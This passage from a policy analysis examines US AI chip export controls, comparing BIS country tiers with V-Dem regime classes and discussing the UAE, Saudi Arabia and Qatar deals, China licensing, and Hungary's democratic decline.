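BIS may have used the regime label without saying so. To check, the table compares the tiers with V-Dem's classes for 2025, from the report by Nord and colleagues. It leaves out the United States. The middle-tier figures are V-Dem's totals minus the other two tiers, and the number of autocracies is approximate because V-Dem rates a few territories separately.

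| Tier, January 2025 | Liberal democracies | Electoral democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top (18 partners) | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Middle | 15 | 53 | About 70 |
| Bottom (22 states, plus Macau, which V-Dem does not rate) | 0 | 0 | 22 |

V-Dem published these classes more than a year after BIS drew up the tiers, so officials could not have consulted them. The previous edition, which covers 2024, has broadly the same results. None of the 18 partners was an autocracy, Hungary and India were electoral autocracies, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia were closed autocracies. The distinction between liberal and electoral democracies is less stable across editions. The United States was still a liberal democracy in that edition, while South Korea had just lost that status for the year its president briefly declared martial law.

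On their own, the top and bottom rows would suggest that BIS sorted countries by whether they were democracies. No autocracy got unrestricted access, and no democracy got a presumption of denial.

That is hard to believe given the middle row, which contains 68 democracies and about 70 autocracies, all with the same cap. Switzerland and Estonia, both liberal democracies, are there with India, Hungary, the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Being a democracy may have been necessary to reach the top tier, but it was not enough, since only about one in five democracies other than the United States did.

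Democracy may not have been necessary either. The 18 partners are also rich, and most are old military allies with long experience of export controls. Separating these explanations would require a rich autocracy with a defence treaty and a clean record on chip diversion, and it is hard to think of one. Singapore comes closest, and BIS left it off the list of partners, but it is also a trading hub that worries American investigators.

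The bottom row covers D:5, a list of countries to which the United States restricts arms sales. Many of their governments are hostile to Washington, at war or notorious for abuses, and such governments are rarely democratic. But the list separates autocracies by their relations with Washington. Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which buy American weapons in bulk, are not under an American arms embargo.

### An older list of favoured countries

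Before it wrote the Diffusion Rule, BIS had a list of trusted countries called Country Group A:5, the most favoured group in the export regulations. Exporters can send its members many sensitive goods under a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. At the time of the Diffusion Rule, the group had some three dozen members, including Japan, South Korea, Argentina and most of NATO. Hungary, India and Türkiye were also members, and V-Dem classes all three as electoral autocracies. Washington added India in 2018 to make defence trade easier. The UAE was not a member at the time of the rule, and its favoured treatment dates from July 2026.

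Seventeen of the 18 top-tier partners were in A:5, and the other, Taiwan, is in A:6, the second favoured group. About 20 members of A:5, including Hungary, India and Türkiye, were in the middle tier. American officials were willing to let exporters send these countries parts for military equipment without individual licences, but wanted to cap their AI chips.

The Diffusion Rule used both lists. For less powerful chips that needed only a notification, BIS would ask whether a company from an A:5 or A:6 country was going to use them itself. A follow-up rule issued the same week set conditions for trusting designers of advanced chips, and according to Perkins Coie, firms located in Taiwan or in an A:1 or A:5 country could qualify. A chip designer in Hungary could therefore be in a trusted location even though data centres there were subject to the middle-tier cap.

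Regime type cannot explain why a country is favoured on one list and capped on the other, because a country has only one V-Dem class at a time. The purposes of the lists explain more. A:5 grew out of decades of defence trade, in which officials mainly wanted to know whether a government would keep sensitive goods from reaching an enemy. The 2025 tiers were about where the largest AI training clusters should be, and BIS openly wanted few of them outside the United States and a small group of partners. A country that guards night-vision equipment well can therefore still be outside that group.

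V-Dem classes Poland, Portugal and Switzerland as democracies, yet, like Hungary and India, they were on the older list but not the newer one. Officials may also have had doubts about Hungarian and Indian democracy.

### From the rescission to the guidance of May 2026

Companies were due to start complying with most of the Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, but shortly before that date the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, so the national caps never had any practical effect. BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice of the rescission and a replacement rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*).

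This returned the four states to their 2023 position. Buyers in Hungary and India again needed no licence for most purchases, while buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia needed one because their countries were still in D:4, a list about missiles. The more democratic pair had easier terms only because they were not on that list.

#### China's case-by-case review

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case license review for Chinese buyers in January 2026. The policy covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, including Nvidia's H200.

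Most of the conditions protect American buyers. An exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that American customers need. It may ship to China and Macau at most half as much of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must name any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips before they leave the country.

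The last condition may have financial consequences. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the United States raised tariffs at the same time on chips covered by the same performance thresholds. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, so those that enter the United States for testing would presumably incur the tariff on their way to China.

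BIS made the change only for end users in China and Macau and kept the presumption of denial for the other D:5 countries. A laboratory in Beirut therefore now faces a stricter policy than one in Shanghai for the same H200. V-Dem classes China as a closed autocracy and Lebanon as an electoral autocracy. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia also faces a presumption of denial for chips that its parent might obtain at home.

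This makes commercial sense, since China is a far larger market than Lebanon. It may also make strategic sense if selling older chips slows Huawei's growth. But it is very hard to reconcile with a policy of keeping advanced AI from autocracies, or even just from adversaries. BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year, although a single application can cover a large number of chips.

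#### The investment-linked draft

In March 2026, news reports described a draft rule that would have linked access to American AI chips to investment in the United States. It had not replaced the Diffusion Rule by the end of May, when BIS still said that the 2025 worldwide requirement was in the regulations.

Money invested is easier to measure than democracy or diversion risk, and a government can't fake it for long. But a test based on investment favours countries with large state funds. Saudi Arabia would pass far more easily than India, and Estonia would struggle. The test would also reward wealth that a ruling family controls directly and can commit by the tens of billions of dollars without a vote. The idea outlasted the draft, and BIS cited Emirati investment among its reasons for favouring the UAE that July.

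#### Headquarters as the test

Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that companies with Chinese parents still need a licence wherever they are. This was necessary because, for the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had moved this older requirement into the same section of the regulations as the new worldwide licence requirement, which BIS then stopped enforcing.

Reuters, cited in Bloomberg Law's *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026), reported that the guidance closed a potential loophole through which companies may already have sold chips to Chinese firms abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security let genuine data centre operators keep using and servicing chips they already had until further notice, and did not require anyone to switch off the chips sold this way.

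The guidance also shows that a year after the announced rescission of the Diffusion Rule, its text was still in the regulations and BIS was declining to enforce most of it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls this a period of regulatory uncertainty. A buyer in Poland or India had to rely on a press release, which a later administration could withdraw much more quickly than a regulation.

Under the guidance, whether a company can buy chips without a licence depends on where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A German-owned firm in Frankfurt could do so, while a Chinese-owned firm in the same building could not. The test focuses on the customer, as the known diversion cases suggest it should. But it works only if exporters can identify the ultimate parent, which was the difficulty with Megaspeed.

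The headquarters test also takes its list of suspect countries from D:5. A company headquartered in Nicaragua or Zimbabwe needs a licence anywhere in the world because of an arms embargo unrelated to computing. A company headquartered in the UAE did not face this rule, even when American officials worried about G42's ties to China.

### Controls outside the United States

Few other governments have had to sort the world's chip buyers, given the American dominance of chip design and the scarcity of Chinese chips.

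The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods is the most developed alternative. A general authorisation lets exporters send most controlled goods to a short list of countries, including the United States, Japan, Australia and Switzerland. All are democracies, though the list also reflects their membership of international export-control arrangements. For other destinations, national authorities decide on each application and must consider human rights and the risk of diversion.

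The European rules differ most from the American ones on surveillance technology. An exporter may need permission to sell a cyber-surveillance product that is not on any control list if it could be meant for internal repression or serious human rights violations. The rule applies to buyers in any country outside the Union, whether or not its government is elected, so it suits concerns about AI-assisted repression better than a list of countries would. But national authorities apply the rule, so Hungary's authority decides on exports by Hungarian companies. Most dual-use goods move freely within the Union, so Hungary's regime type makes no difference under European law to a German company selling there.

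Since 2023, the Netherlands has required the Dutch manufacturer ASML to get a national licence before exporting outside the European Union some of the advanced lithography machines that factories need to make advanced chips. The measure names no country, although it was widely understood to be aimed at China. This lets the government avoid the embarrassment of publicly ranking countries, but officials still have to decide which buyers to trust, and outsiders can't see their criteria.

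## Two Gulf monarchies as partners: the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

V-Dem classifies both the UAE and Saudi Arabia as closed autocracies, and until July 2026 American chip rules also treated them much alike. Buyers in both countries needed a licence for AI chips, and both countries had a state-backed AI company chaired by a senior royal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then allowed the Emirati government and G42 to buy chips without a licence, while Saudi buyers still have to apply for one. Regime type cannot explain this difference, so comparing the two countries can help identify what does.

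Qatar, another Gulf monarchy, got its own terms in November 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets out a ceiling of 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with conditions on physical access, remote access and customer checks. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".)

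| Terms in early December 2026 | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed AI company | G42 | Humain | QAI |
| Chips approved for that company | Up to 35,000 in November 2025, no stated limit since July 2026 | Up to 35,000 in November 2025 | Up to 100,000 through 2028 |
| Does the company need a licence? | Not before 6 April 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| Do government agencies need one? | No | Yes | Yes |
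| American companies' data centres | No licence for eight named companies | Licence needed | Up to 200,000 chips through 2028 |

### G42 and its break with China

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs both G42 and the investment firm MGX. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, so G42 could hardly refuse a request from the state.

Washington's doubts about G42 mostly concerned China. Huawei had supplied the company with servers and other data centre equipment. In December 2023, about two months after the United States extended its chip controls to the UAE, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised to phase out Huawei hardware and wind down the company's ties with other Chinese partners, as Fortune (2023) reported.

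G42's $10 billion technology fund, 42XFund, then said it had sold all its investments in China. According to the Financial Times' *Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US*, two people familiar with the matter said it had sold shares in TikTok's owner, ByteDance, worth an estimated $100 million. The fund would not discuss individual deals or the total size of its Chinese holdings, so it is hard to tell how much it gave up.

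These concessions allowed Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security and the responsible use of AI, in what Microsoft called the first agreement of its kind.

The arrangement put a large American company in a good position to notice if G42 returned to its Chinese suppliers. It also gave that company a financial interest in the partnership's survival, which could make it a less reliable monitor. Some Pentagon officials still doubted that G42 would separate from China completely, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025).

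G42 went further in February 2026, when it built monitoring to American specifications into its own data centres, as reported in The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. These steps are decent evidence that withholding chips can change how a state-backed company behaves. G42 replaced a major supplier and sold valuable shares within months of the new controls. American officials got these changes without asking for any change in how the UAE is governed, which they probably could not have got.

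### A 5-gigawatt plan and 35,000 chips

Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the Abu Dhabi AI campus in May 2025. The campus is the centrepiece of the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, a framework between the two governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5-gigawatt site, the largest of its kind outside the United States, with a 1-gigawatt data centre as its first phase. G42 leads the project's consortium.

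The campus includes Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank as partners (G42, 2025). Because the cluster's customer is an American company, the headline figure of 5 gigawatts overstates how much computing power the Emirati state will control.

Chip deliveries were slow because the 2023 licence requirement for the UAE and Saudi Arabia was still in force. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes months of friction inside the American government. The Commerce Department reportedly held out until the UAE acted on its investment pledges, the State Department hinted at unease about sensitive technology, and members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about Emirati links with China.

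Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that G42 stressed its security measures in these talks. It also quotes an analyst who thought the Saudi deals were "stalling even more".

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 chips to G42 and the same number to Humain. Just Security estimates that this is enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. In the UAE, that would be a tenth of Stargate UAE and 2% of the full 5-gigawatt campus, which would need about 1.75 million chips at the same ratio. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year for itself, and by July 2026 it had received only a "first batch" of unknown size.

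The two monarchies had equal approvals in November 2025, so an explanation of why the UAE pulled ahead has to account for the following eight months as well as older differences between them.

### The July 2026 rule

BIS put the new terms for the UAE into effect on 10 July 2026 and published them in the Federal Register four days later. It did not invite public comment beforehand, and it classed the rule as "not significant" for White House review.

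#### Country Group A:5

BIS removed the UAE from two restrictive groups, D:3 (chemical and biological concerns) and D:4 (missiles), and added it to A:5, the most favoured group. The change made more licence exceptions available, most importantly Strategic Trade Authorization, which can cover military goods, some satellites and equipment for nuclear power stations.

The UAE's move from D:4 to A:5 would normally have ended the chip licence requirement for nearly every buyer in the country. BIS kept the requirement through a special provision that exempts only buyers BIS approves. A private hospital in Dubai therefore needs a licence for advanced AI chips while one in Budapest does not, even though the UAE and Hungary are both in A:5.

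Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* corrects some press reports that military goods, satellites and advanced computing hardware had become licence-free for the UAE in general. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of G42's cloud company Core42, also complained of "inaccurate" commentary and said that the change would strengthen AI security. His complaint is fair for most Emirati companies, although Core42 itself did get licence-free chips.

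#### Government agencies

Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces, can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence and use Strategic Trade Authorization in full. Their approval has no expiry date, but it does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors. This exclusion should stop a ministry from buying chips on a company's behalf.

This clause is hard to reconcile with the usual reason for keeping AI from autocracies, that the government might use it against its own people. Someone with that worry would trust an Emirati hospital more than the Emirati security services, but BIS did the reverse and made no exception for police or intelligence agencies.

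The licence exception also covers some goods that BIS controls for "crime control" reasons. BIS normally considers the buying government's human rights record when an exporter applies for a licence for such goods. Exporters using the exception do not apply for a licence, so this review does not take place.

#### The named companies

BIS named two Emirati companies, G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42. Both can receive AI chips without a licence but cannot use Strategic Trade Authorization. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries get both privileges in the UAE: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not on the list, although it has an Emirati shareholder. BIS did not limit how many chips any listed company can receive.

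The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user of the chips are on the approved list, so G42 cannot use it to later pass hardware to an unapproved firm. But a customer who rents computing time remotely probably does not count as an end user, and much of the criticism of the rule concerns that gap.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS says it will weigh American security and foreign policy interests, including the company's compliance record. The Defense Department ordinarily helps review export licences but has no stated role in this process, despite its earlier doubts about G42.

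#### Favourable review for MGX

MGX is not on the approved list, but BIS promised to "favorably review" licence applications that involve the company and the export of semiconductors and servers to the UAE. BIS gave no reason for singling out MGX.

BIS may have had an ordinary commercial reason to offer MGX advance assurance in the rule. MGX has raised $49 billion for an AI fund and wants more than $100 billion in assets across the industry, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*, so it may well finance or buy hardware for Emirati data centres. But other investors do that too, and BIS did not offer them the same assurance.

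#### The expiry date

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In its explanation of the rule, BIS says the two must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again through the process open to everyone else. It does not say what counts as a U.S. company. An American majority shareholder might be enough, or BIS might want the headquarters to move. The expiry also has no exception for a company that becomes American in time, so G42 would still need BIS to act.

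#### Chinese customers

Just Security's most serious criticism was that the rule removed the limits on remote access from China. The Commerce Department had imposed those limits as conditions of individual licences, so they do not apply to buyers who need no licence.

BIS fixed part of this problem in November 2026 with a remote-access rule whose licence requirement also applies in the UAE, though it may not have had the UAE in mind. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, only about 760 H100s, supplied to companies from China or another arms-embargoed state. The rule also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after its chips arrive.

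G42's privileges do not exempt it from this requirement. BIS wrote in July that approval does not override its separate controls on particular uses and users, and the November requirement is one of those controls. Any Emirati data centre that was already serving such customers above the threshold has until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed. It also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could lose their status in the export control system. The UAE has more to lose than Saudi Arabia because it was newly placed in Country Group A:5.

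This doesn't fully answer the criticism. Under the old licences, G42 had to accept reporting and security conditions before it received any chips. The November rule depends more on data centres and exporters knowing who their customers are and being honest about it. The monitoring G42 installed in February should help, as long as it stays in place.

### Selling G42 to Americans

Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American owners. Reports differ on how far this has gone. In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). Bloomberg, as cited by The Next Web, reported exploratory talks with American companies about a majority stake, which would secure G42's chip supply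 after April.

A sale would give the US government more legal power over the company. The government could compel an American parent to produce records or stop a service, which it can't easily do to a firm owned by the Emirati ruling family. But the machines would still be in Abu Dhabi, under Emirati police and courts, and the Emirati state would presumably remain a major customer.

The Next Web points out that the UAE has pledged $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States, yet its AI champion still has only temporary permission to buy chips. For Washington, the expiry date is one of the rule's better features because it leaves something to bargain with. The government agencies' approval does not expire, so Washington has this leverage over the company but not over the army.

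### Humain

Humain has had less attention from American regulators, and its public plans are much larger than its licences allow. In November 2025 it said it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, but the approval it received the same day was for up to 35,000, less than 6% of that number. It received at least some Blackwell chips the following month, and Saudi government services reportedly use them.

Humain also plans a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI. The centre would need about 175,000 chips at the ratio Just Security used. xAI is on BIS's approved list for the UAE, so it could equip a data centre near Abu Dhabi without a licence but would need one near Riyadh, although the two countries have the same type of regime.

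In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a smaller and more concrete expansion of around 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, reports that work starts in the last quarter of 2026, with large-scale deployment from mid-2027. An unnamed American customer will take 50 megawatts, about 60% of the capacity, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips a year earlier, more than the expansion requires, but Humain has already received part of that allowance and may need another licence for the later phases.

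While G42 was discussing a sale to Americans, Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, bought 49% of Humain for $2.6 billion. The deal closed around the start of November 2026 (Arab News, *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*, 2026) and values Humain at about $5.3 billion. If Washington asked Saudi Arabia for an American majority, as it has asked of G42, either Aramco or the sovereign wealth fund that founded Humain would have to sell.

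Both companies depend on Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had close relationships with Gulf leaders before he left in November 2026. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the existing deals are based on agreements between governments and should survive. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expects Nvidia to honour its contracts, focus more on compliance and announce fewer new deals.

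The upheaval also gave Congress a chance to legislate. Senior members of both parties want to add chip controls to the annual defence bill, possibly including the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act.

### Why the UAE got more

BIS justified the July rule by citing Emirati investment and export controls, the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner since September 2024, its position as the largest American trading partner in the Middle East, and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. These are serious reasons for Washington to value the UAE, but they don't explain as well why it values the UAE so much more than Saudi Arabia.

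#### War service

The war is the explanation that best fits the timing, because it began after the Commerce Department approved equal numbers of chips for G42 and Humain and before BIS gave the UAE better terms. Just Security, which is very critical of the rule, also writes that rewarding "a close and vocal supporter" was probably one of the aims.

Israel also fought beside the United States but did not receive a similar promotion, which counts against this explanation. This objection may be weaker than it looks, because the UAE had more to gain from a promotion. Israel is already in A:6, the second most favoured group, so its companies could buy AI chips without the licence that Emirati companies needed.

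Service in a war also has little to do with whether chips will be safe. It is a natural reason to let the Emirati armed forces buy military equipment more easily, but a much weaker reason to let G42 buy unlimited AI chips, because a government can be a loyal ally against Iran and still do business with China.

#### Investment

Emirati investment probably secured the first chip shipments. The Commerce Department reportedly approved the November 2025 sale only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges, which total $1.4 trillion.

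But Qatar's case suggests that investment does not secure A:5 status. When the U.S. Department of Commerce announced Qatar's chip deal, it cited an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, nearly as much as the Emirati pledge. Qatar still got a numerical ceiling and security conditions, and its government agencies got no exemption. Pledges are also an imprecise measure, since governments count them generously and spread them over many years.

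#### Security commitments

G42 has made more documented concessions than Humain, including the removal of Huawei equipment, the sale of Chinese shares, Microsoft's assurances and the February 2026 monitoring. An official who wanted to upgrade one of the two countries could therefore make a stronger case for the UAE. The monitoring came after November 2025, so it also fits the timing.

Just Security finds no sign that the UAE made any new security commitment in return for the July rule, or any visible concession on China or Russia. That is too harsh if one counts the promise to make G42 American, but the rest of the criticism seems right. Earlier commitments had earned licences with conditions. In July, BIS dropped the licence requirement and so gave up its means of imposing those conditions.

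The two countries' formal defence ties with the United States also differ little. Trump announced in November 2025 that Saudi Arabia would become a major non-NATO ally, a status that brings easier access to American arms.

#### The Trump family's business

Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Emirati investors paid $500 million for almost half of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Sheikh Tahnoun backed the purchase. A report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee links the purchase to at least ten later policy decisions that benefited the UAE, including decisions on its access to chips, and presents them as the result of corruption.

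MGX also has a connection to the Trump family's businesses. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the July rule. The White House has denied that the family's businesses influence the president's decisions.

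The same Emirati official backed an investment in the president's family business and chairs the companies that the president's Commerce Department favoured. This is a clear conflict of interest, whether or not it changed anything. No published evidence shows that anyone traded the investment for favourable treatment.

The comparison with Saudi Arabia weakens the simplest version of the accusation. Ten months after the World Liberty purchase, the Commerce Department approved no more chips for G42 than for Humain. Saudi Arabia also has financial ties to Trump's relatives. Its sovereign wealth fund invested $2 billion in the firm of his son-in-law, Jared Kushner, after Trump's first term. A list of ten favourable decisions would be more informative if compared with a similar list for Saudi Arabia or Qatar, which have also benefited under this administration.

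On the other hand, resistance inside the government could explain why a favour took 18 months. And BIS's stated grounds, which are the war, trade and export controls, are reasons to favour a country, or perhaps a company with a strong compliance record. They don't explain why a rule about a country should contain a promise to one investment firm, MGX.

Most likely, the war gave the administration a reason to act, and it could cite G42's record in support. The business ties may have made the terms more generous, particularly for MGX, but without testimony or documents no one can tell by how much.

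#### Saudi Arabia's side of it

Saudi demand may explain some of the gap. Just Security reports signs of weaker demand in the region for the most advanced chips. Humain's executives drew mockery online after a May 2026 podcast appearance in which they offered few specifics. Even before the war, Saudi officials had begun to stress practical applications over training new models. A government that isn't ready to install hundreds of thousands of chips has less reason to use its political influence to get them.

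Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel will probably ask for the Emirati terms anyway. Just Security doubts that Washington can keep favouring the UAE over its neighbours. If Saudi Arabia did get the same status, the main effect of the July rule would have been to set a new standard for what Washington offers Gulf states in return for friendly relations.

The UAE also gained influence in the United States. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) notes that the rule reduces some mandatory filings with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases for security risks. A filing can be compulsory if the investor would need an export licence for the American company's technology. Easing exports to the UAE may therefore reduce the number of Emirati investments that Washington hears about in advance.

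### Data centres within missile range

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian forces retaliated against the Gulf monarchies, and data centres in Bahrain and the UAE were among their first targets. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March 2026 and were still offline in July. Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening Stargate UAE. After a ceasefire collapsed in July, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again.

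Speed had been the Gulf's great advantage. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and 24 in the United States, according to a model that Just Security cites. For the UAE, the model now assumes a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs (excluding computers) and annual war insurance at 0.5% of the capital cost. On those assumptions, which Just Security calls conservative, connection takes about four months longer in the UAE than in the United States, and returns are lower.

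Staff can also leave, and foreign specialists with skills in demand elsewhere have less reason than locals to stay through a war. One estimate is that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists studied in the country, compared with more than half of Saudi Arabia's. On this measure Saudi Arabia is the safer host, although the United States has given it worse terms.

This has little to do with how the host is governed. Israel, which holds contested elections, is also within range of Iranian missiles. The UAE's close ties with Washington, which helped it get the chips, may even have made its data centres more attractive targets. A supplier that wanted to know whether its hardware would still be running in five years would learn more from the host's location than from its V-Dem democracy score.

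The strikes also affect the case for selling. In 2025, some observers thought Gulf governments wanted American AI companies on their soil partly because Washington would then have to defend them. Amazon's presence in Bahrain did not deter the attacks. If the United States decided to protect such sites, it would take on a military commitment through a series of commercial licences, which seems strange.

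### Repression at home and the war in Sudan

The published conditions on Gulf chip sales are meant to keep China out. The Commerce Department's description of the Qatari deal, which the department likens to earlier deals in the region, covers who may enter the building, who may log in and who the customers are. Neither that description nor the July rule includes any limit on what the host government may do to its own citizens with the computing power.

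The omission matters more for G42 than for most companies, because a researcher has linked it to ToTok, a messaging app that Emirati authorities reportedly used for surveillance. G42's concessions since 2023 concern Chinese equipment, Chinese shares and American monitoring of data centres. A security service could meet all of these conditions and still use the chips to read dissidents' messages. Saudi Arabia's licences are no stricter on this point, as far as anyone outside can tell, but the kingdom must return for each new approval, and a future administration could add a condition then.

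Another worry is that the UAE may have armed the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army. In 2024 a United Nations panel of experts reported credible evidence of Emirati military supplies to the group. In January 2025 the US government determined that the group had committed genocide in Darfur, and it sanctioned seven companies in the UAE for their links to the group. The UAE denies arming it.

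BIS did not mention Sudan when it gave the UAE its new status, and its critics have concentrated on China and the Trump family. But the accusation is directly relevant, because the rule gives the Emirati armed forces easier access to American military goods and AI chips on the understanding that they will not pass them on. If the UN experts are right, the UAE secretly armed a party that an international embargo on Darfur was meant to keep from getting weapons, which is what officials mean by diversion when they discuss chips.

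Sudan is one of the few available tests of how the Emirati government handles controlled goods when complying would go against its interests. Its conduct there deserves at least as much weight as the export control laws that BIS praised, even though a state might break an embargo in Sudan, where it expected few consequences, and still keep its word to Washington about China, where it has a great deal to lose.

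## Hungary: competitive authoritarianism inside NATO and the European Union

Hungary joined NATO in 1999 and the European Union in 2004, when most observers regarded it as a success of the transition from communism. Both organisations describe themselves as communities of democracies, but neither can easily act against a member that stops being democratic. NATO's founding treaty has no procedure for expelling anyone. The EU checks that candidates are democratic before it admits them, but it can suspend a member's voting rights only if all the other governments agree that the member is seriously breaching the Union's values.

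The *Autocracy Playbook* (2026), published by the free-market think-tank network EPICENTER, argues that Viktor Orbán used EU membership as a source of money and a shield against foreign criticism. In 2004, a supplier that trusted allies would have treated Hungary the same way as one that trusted democracies. By 2018, when V-Dem first classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy, the two suppliers would have treated it differently.

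### How Fidesz tilted the contest

Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to write a new constitution without opposition votes. It enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and changed the nomination rules so that the governing majority could choose the judges. It also cut parliament from 386 seats to 199 and added the winning candidates' surplus votes to their party's national total, which favours the largest party. In 2018, friendly owners gave more than 400 media outlets to a single pro-government foundation.

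Hungary's score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index fell by 0.451 between 2009 and 2025. Nord and colleagues list 24 countries whose current decline began after a period of relative stability, and Hungary has declined the most.

The April 2026 election shows how these advantages worked. International observers reported that voters had a genuine choice but that there was "no level playing field". Their findings appear in the *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) from ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The authorities had redrawn more than a third of the single-member districts in 2024 without involving an independent body. Members picked by the governing parties dominated the National Election Commission, which refused on technical grounds to consider half of the cases brought before election day. Parliament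 had abolished limits on campaign spending, and government advertising repeated Fidesz's messages.

But candidates campaigned freely, and the observers assessed voting positively in 99% of the polling stations they visited. This is very close to what Levitsky and Way mean by competitive authoritarianism.

### Pegasus

In 2021 a group of news organisations obtained a list of phone numbers that customers of NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, had apparently selected as possible targets. More than 300 of the numbers were Hungarian. Amnesty International found traces of Pegasus on the phones of two investigative journalists, and a senior Fidesz politician later admitted that the interior ministry had bought the spyware. Hungary's data protection authority investigated and said in 2022 that it had found nothing unlawful.

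That may be right, because Hungarian law let the justice minister, rather than a judge, approve surveillance for national security purposes. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled in 2016 that Hungary's rules on such surveillance did not adequately protect privacy, but the system stayed in place.

Israel's defence ministry licenses exports of these tools. According to Israeli press reports, it cut its list of approved destinations from 102 countries to 37 in November 2021, and the new list excluded Hungary, Poland, the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Suppliers do not usually treat elected governments and absolute monarchies alike. The decision came after the sale and the scandal, too late to help the people whose phones Hungarian agencies had already searched.

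### Facial recognition at banned marches

In March 2025 parliament banned public assemblies that break the "child protection" law of 2021, which restricted minors' access to depictions of homosexuality and gender change. The obvious target was Budapest Pride. The legislation also let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended a banned assembly, an offence that carries a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Police can send photographs to a state forensic institute, which compares them with a database built from identity documents.

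Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited police from using this technology to identify people remotely in public places in real time, except to find victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Identifying people for walking in a banned march fits none of these exceptions, so Hungarian police would almost certainly break the Act if they matched faces during the march.

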